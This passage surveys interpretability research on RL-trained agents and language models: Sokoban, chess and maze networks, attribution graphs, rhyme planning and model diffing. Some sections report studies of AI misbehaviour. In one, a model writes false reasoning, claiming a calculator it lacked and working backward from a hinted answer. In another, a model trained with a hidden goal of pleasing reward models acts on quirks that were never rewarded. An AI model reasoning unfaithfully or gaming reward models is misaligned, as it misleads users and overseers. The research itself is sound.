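The table applies the same tests to the explanations of DRC(3,3), the Leela networks and Mini and colleagues' maze network. The explanation of DRC(3,3), the Sokoban agent, is the strongest on how the computation works, but nobody has measured what share of the agent's decisions it accounts for. All three explanations lack this measurement, and it is their most serious gap, because an explanation can be right about every example the researchers chose and still cover little of what the network does.

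| Test | Sokoban | Chess | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | Yes, future moves of boxes and agent | Yes, the 3rd move in selected puzzles | Partly, cheese position visible in 11 channels |
| Causally used | Yes, editing the plan changes the route | Yes, patching squares and cutting attention change the move | Yes, but other parts also carry the cheese's position |
| Sources traced | Largely, from the board to the planned path | Partly, through attention heads and sparse features | Not tested |
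| Weights read | Partly, mostly as averages over kernels | Not tested directly; sparse models approximate BT4's layers | Not tested |
| Share of behaviour covered | Not tested; mainly explains routes for one box | Not tested; evidence comes mostly from selected puzzles | Not tested; edits work less well in large mazes |
| New behaviour predicted | Yes, stronger kernels solved boards up to 40×40 | Partly, steering against safety recovered 71.7% of forgotten puzzles | Partly, the agent often goes to a false cheese position |
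| Replicated across training runs | Largely, similar parts in four more networks | Partly, forgotten puzzles in several networks; the look-ahead circuit not tested on retrained copies | Not tested |

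## Applying the methods to language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is therefore a policy network, with the text as its observation and tokens as its actions. Developers first train it to predict existing text (pretraining), then tune it by reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

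A language model trained by reinforcement learning is harder to explain than DRC(3,3) for reasons besides its size. DRC(3,3) started from random weights, so whatever algorithm it runs came from training on reward. A language model already has most of its circuits when reinforcement learning begins, so an explanation of the finished model may reveal nothing about what the reward contributed. Single actions also matter less. One push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, but many of the hundreds of tokens in an answer could change without affecting its meaning. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of the computation passes through text.

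The goal is harder to state as well. The rules of Sokoban give the reward exactly, but a reward model is itself a large network that needs explaining. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for this, calls reward models the least mechanistically understood part of the training process. A reward model computes the reward by multiplying its final activations by one list of weights, so the tools can split the reward into a sum of contributions from earlier components. In two production reward models, these contributions didn't predict which components mattered causally. This may be because a component that adds little to the reward directly can still matter if later components use its output. Even a full account of the reward model would give only the goal of training, which the trained model may not share, as in Hubinger and colleagues' red door example.

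Decision transformers are small transformers that choose actions, as policy networks do, but learn by prediction, as language models do in pretraining. They train on recorded games, predicting the player's action from the current state and a target total reward. Researchers studied one with a single layer and two attention heads in a grid world with moving obstacles. With a target of −1, it normally kept off the goal square, but it could walk onto the square when they removed one head. When they removed the other head, it ran into obstacles even with a target of 0.9. The two heads therefore support different behaviour, but because the network learned by prediction, its circuits can't show how reward shapes a policy.

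### Three separate questions

Suppose a language model gets 40% of long multiplications right before reinforcement learning and 90% after it. A researcher could ask three things.

1. What does the model compute in one forward pass, between reading the text so far and choosing the next token?
2. What does it compute across many passes, by writing text and reading it back?
3. What did reinforcement learning change?

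The model might multiply single digits within a forward pass and write the partial products in its output. Reinforcement learning might have improved this multiplication, or only made the model write down partial products more often. We couldn't determine which from even a complete explanation of how the trained model computes its answer.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known answer to the first question concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the model had candidates for the last word before it began the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

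Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features contributed to one output token. It works like Palit and colleagues' traces from probes, with cross-layer transcoders replacing the MLPs and attention frozen, but it starts from the output token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoders had 30 million features in total. Wherever their output differs from the real MLP's, the researchers add the difference back as an "error node", so that the substitute model's output on the prompt exactly matches the original's. They then prune the features and connections with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, reports that pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

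In the graph for "rabbit", the sound of "it" activates rhyme features, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line starts. The "rabbit" features also help produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, since a comparison is one way to lead up to "rabbit".

A graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the claim on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also tried suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green", at one token at a time. This changed the last word only at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature there made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. These lines often didn't rhyme with the first, and in those cases nothing later in the line restored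 the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model ended the second with "green".

The interventions are good evidence that the model uses a word it has selected in advance, but we know less about how often it does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoders missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Across all the behaviour they studied, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts.

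### The same test on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tried a simpler version on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with each of two rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token near the end of a first line usually switched the rhyme of the second line. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one does without this addition.

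To test whether the words before the rhyme had also changed, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. If the remaining words lead towards a rhyme, the model should still tend to produce it. Every model did so more often than chance, and nearly as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. Steering also worked on questions with one-noun answers. Steering from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

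The rhyme result may not require planning. For most models, steering worked only on the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. An edit there might just make the model treat the first line as ending in a different sound. Each later word could then depend on that sound without the model choosing a rhyme word in advance. Steering at the line break is better evidence of a stored plan, because a line break has no sound of its own, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

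In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the information forward. They replaced only these heads' activations with the values from a steered run. In one couplet, the steered continuation's score minus the original's was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads' activations replaced. Replacing them produced 7.21 points of the 8.08-point increase from steering, or 89%. Across the four couplets they analyzed, this share ranged from 59% to 93%.

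The models only partly meet Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. They contain information about a future word, and it affects what they write before reaching that word. But no experiment shows a model evaluating "rabbit" and "habit" by the lines they would lead to. The plan also represents only the future word, not the steps leading to it, whereas DRC(3,3)'s path channels mark every push. Maar and colleagues found the effect in models before any instruction tuning, so reinforcement learning isn't needed to produce it, although tuned models scored higher.

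### Why one graph is not a general algorithm

An attribution graph is exact for its own prompt because of its error nodes and frozen attention. Both would be different on another prompt, so the graph may not be accurate there. In the same way, the line 6*x* − 9 is tangent to the curve *x*² at *x* = 3 and approximates it well only nearby. At 3.1, the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at 10 they give 51 and 100.

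Freezing attention also hides some of the most interesting steps. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, a model that reads "Aunt" again will predict "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this case shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On multiple-choice questions, the graph also misses how the model recognizes the right option. Graphs normally leave out inactive features too, although a model may give an answer because something switched off the features for declining to answer.

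Feature splitting, which left the labels of Leela's features incomplete, is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Someone comparing the twelve graphs could conclude that the model has several mechanisms for one simple task.

The substitute can also respond to changes differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they differed more with each further layer. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains of them.

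Finding a general rule would require reading the transcoders' weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to interpret because many link unrelated features that are rarely active together. Addition was an exception because they could test features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and feeds into features for answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found that it is also active in text without a written sum, such as when the model predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A feature with such a precise effect outside written sums is much closer to a piece of an algorithm than anything in a single graph.

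### Computing through written text

When a model reasons in writing, its text is a kind of memory that, unlike DRC(3,3)'s, anyone can read. But later forward passes can also attend to activations at earlier tokens, which is how a planned rhyme influences the rest of the line before the rhyme is written. And if the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly encourage the written steps to match the model's computation.

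Lindsey and colleagues compared cases where a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation with cases where it doesn't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph of its computation showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. The model can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In another, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. Because the cosine would have to be multiplied by 5 to get the final answer, the model divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8.

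The researchers confirmed the backward step by suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to match, but in the square-root problem it gave the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested. The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint, since that depends on attention. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find when they designed the prompts.

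Each graph explains one token. A chain of reasoning with 2,000 tokens would need 2,000 graphs, plus an account of how earlier tokens affect later ones. Small game-playing policies have the same problem when they rely on memory, but a researcher can look for one update rule that applies at every step. In a language model, the rule that applies at every token is the whole network.

### What reinforcement learning changed

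Barez and colleagues call comparing two related models "model diffing". Researchers have compared the weights, attention heads and features of language models before and after reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes only small subnetworks, even though developers commonly let it adjust every weight. This leaves fewer weights to examine, but a small change to the weights can still change the algorithm substantially. In the corridor with the light, for example, raising a single weight from 0.9 to 1.5 turned a fading memory into a permanent one.

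*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared circuits in versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics. One version was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Other versions were trained to imitate worked solutions. The study looked for new attention heads, meaning those that were in the circuit for competition problems only after training. GRPO produced far fewer new heads than imitation did, and they were spread across the layers. Some of the heads found after GRPO also appeared after imitation. However, a head can enter a circuit because its influence has risen just above the cutoff, so a "new" head may have been doing the same job before training.

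Such comparisons also need circuits that are about equally faithful at every stage. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), which is about fine-tuning in general, checked this at the start and at ten later points in training. Faithfulness stayed above 80% except on addition and subtraction before tuning, where it was 77.52%. Without that check, an apparent change in the circuit could be a failure to find it in one of the models.

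*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a fixed sparse autoencoder to identify features that were new, stronger or weaker after training. Adding the relevant features to the original model's activations recovered around 80% of the improvement from training. For example, if the original model solved 40% of problems and the trained model solved 70%, adding the features would raise the original to about 64%. The study concludes that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

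That conclusion fits the weight and circuit comparisons, but it depends on the method. If the autoencoder had learned its features from the original model alone, it would be poorly suited to finding new ones. Steering shows that amplifying certain features is enough to produce most of the gain, but the trained model may get its gain differently. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activity after training than before, which could come from existing circuits becoming more active or from new circuits.

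The most detailed account of a goal learned in training comes from a model built to have one. Marks and colleagues trained it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then used imitation and reinforcement learning to make it act on some of these quirks, and it began to act on others that no training had rewarded. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the quirks that was active in all 100 dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the dialogue format from the same questions, the feature was active in only one.

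Suppressing this and related features cut the model's probability of adding an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. For chocolate, which training had rewarded directly, the graph showed a stronger route that bypassed these features. So the model had learned both a general habit of doing what reward models score highly and at least one specific habit. The experiment can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation, and the researchers knew in advance what goal to look for.

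### Learning within a prompt

A study with a similar-sounding subject asks something else. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play simple games described in its prompt, and looked for a signal that many reinforcement learning programs use. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the estimated future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. After the action, the program receives a reward *r*, observes the next state *s*′, and computes the temporal-difference error

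δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. If the old estimate was 2, the reward is 0, the best next estimate is 5 and γ is 0.9, then δ is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The result was better than expected, so the program raises its estimate.

In one game, the language model made two left-or-right choices per round and received a reward only after the second. Over 30 rounds, the first seven of them random, it did better than chance and often found the best policy. A learning program that used δ matched its choices better than one that used only immediate rewards. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers and found a feature in layer 34 whose activation correlated with δ at 0.58. Switching this feature off made the model play worse and match the learning program less closely, while switching off the feature least related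 to δ did not weaken the match.

A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and this was the best match among many features. The interventions make the evidence more convincing, as does a second task in which the model predicted the moves of agents learning to cross a 5×5 grid. There, switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 reduced the model's accuracy much more than switching off unrelated ones.

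In Demircan and colleagues' games, the model's weights stay fixed, the signal is in the activations, and whatever the model learns is gone when the prompt ends. This differs from training by reinforcement learning, in which a program outside the network computes the error and uses it to change the weights. The researchers attribute the signal to training on next-token prediction alone. The signal therefore belongs to the first two questions, about what a finished model computes.

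### Which steps have been repeated

Researchers can find and edit representations in language models about as well as in games, and they have repeated the rhyme experiment on more separately trained networks than they have any Sokoban experiment. Tracing sources works for some prompts, as long as attention isn't central to the computation. Reading a rule from the weights has worked only for narrow tasks such as addition, and only by using a substitute for the model's own weights.

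Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened DRC(3,3)'s kernels and got it to solve larger boards. No comparison described here identifies an algorithm that a language model learned through reinforcement learning, let alone in enough detail to predict which weights to strengthen.

A small open model would be a good place to try these methods, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides tools that anyone can use to make attribution graphs for several popular ones. A researcher could save copies of the model while training it by reinforcement learning on one narrow task, trace the same prompts in each copy, and use the differences between the graphs to predict which new problems the final copy would solve.
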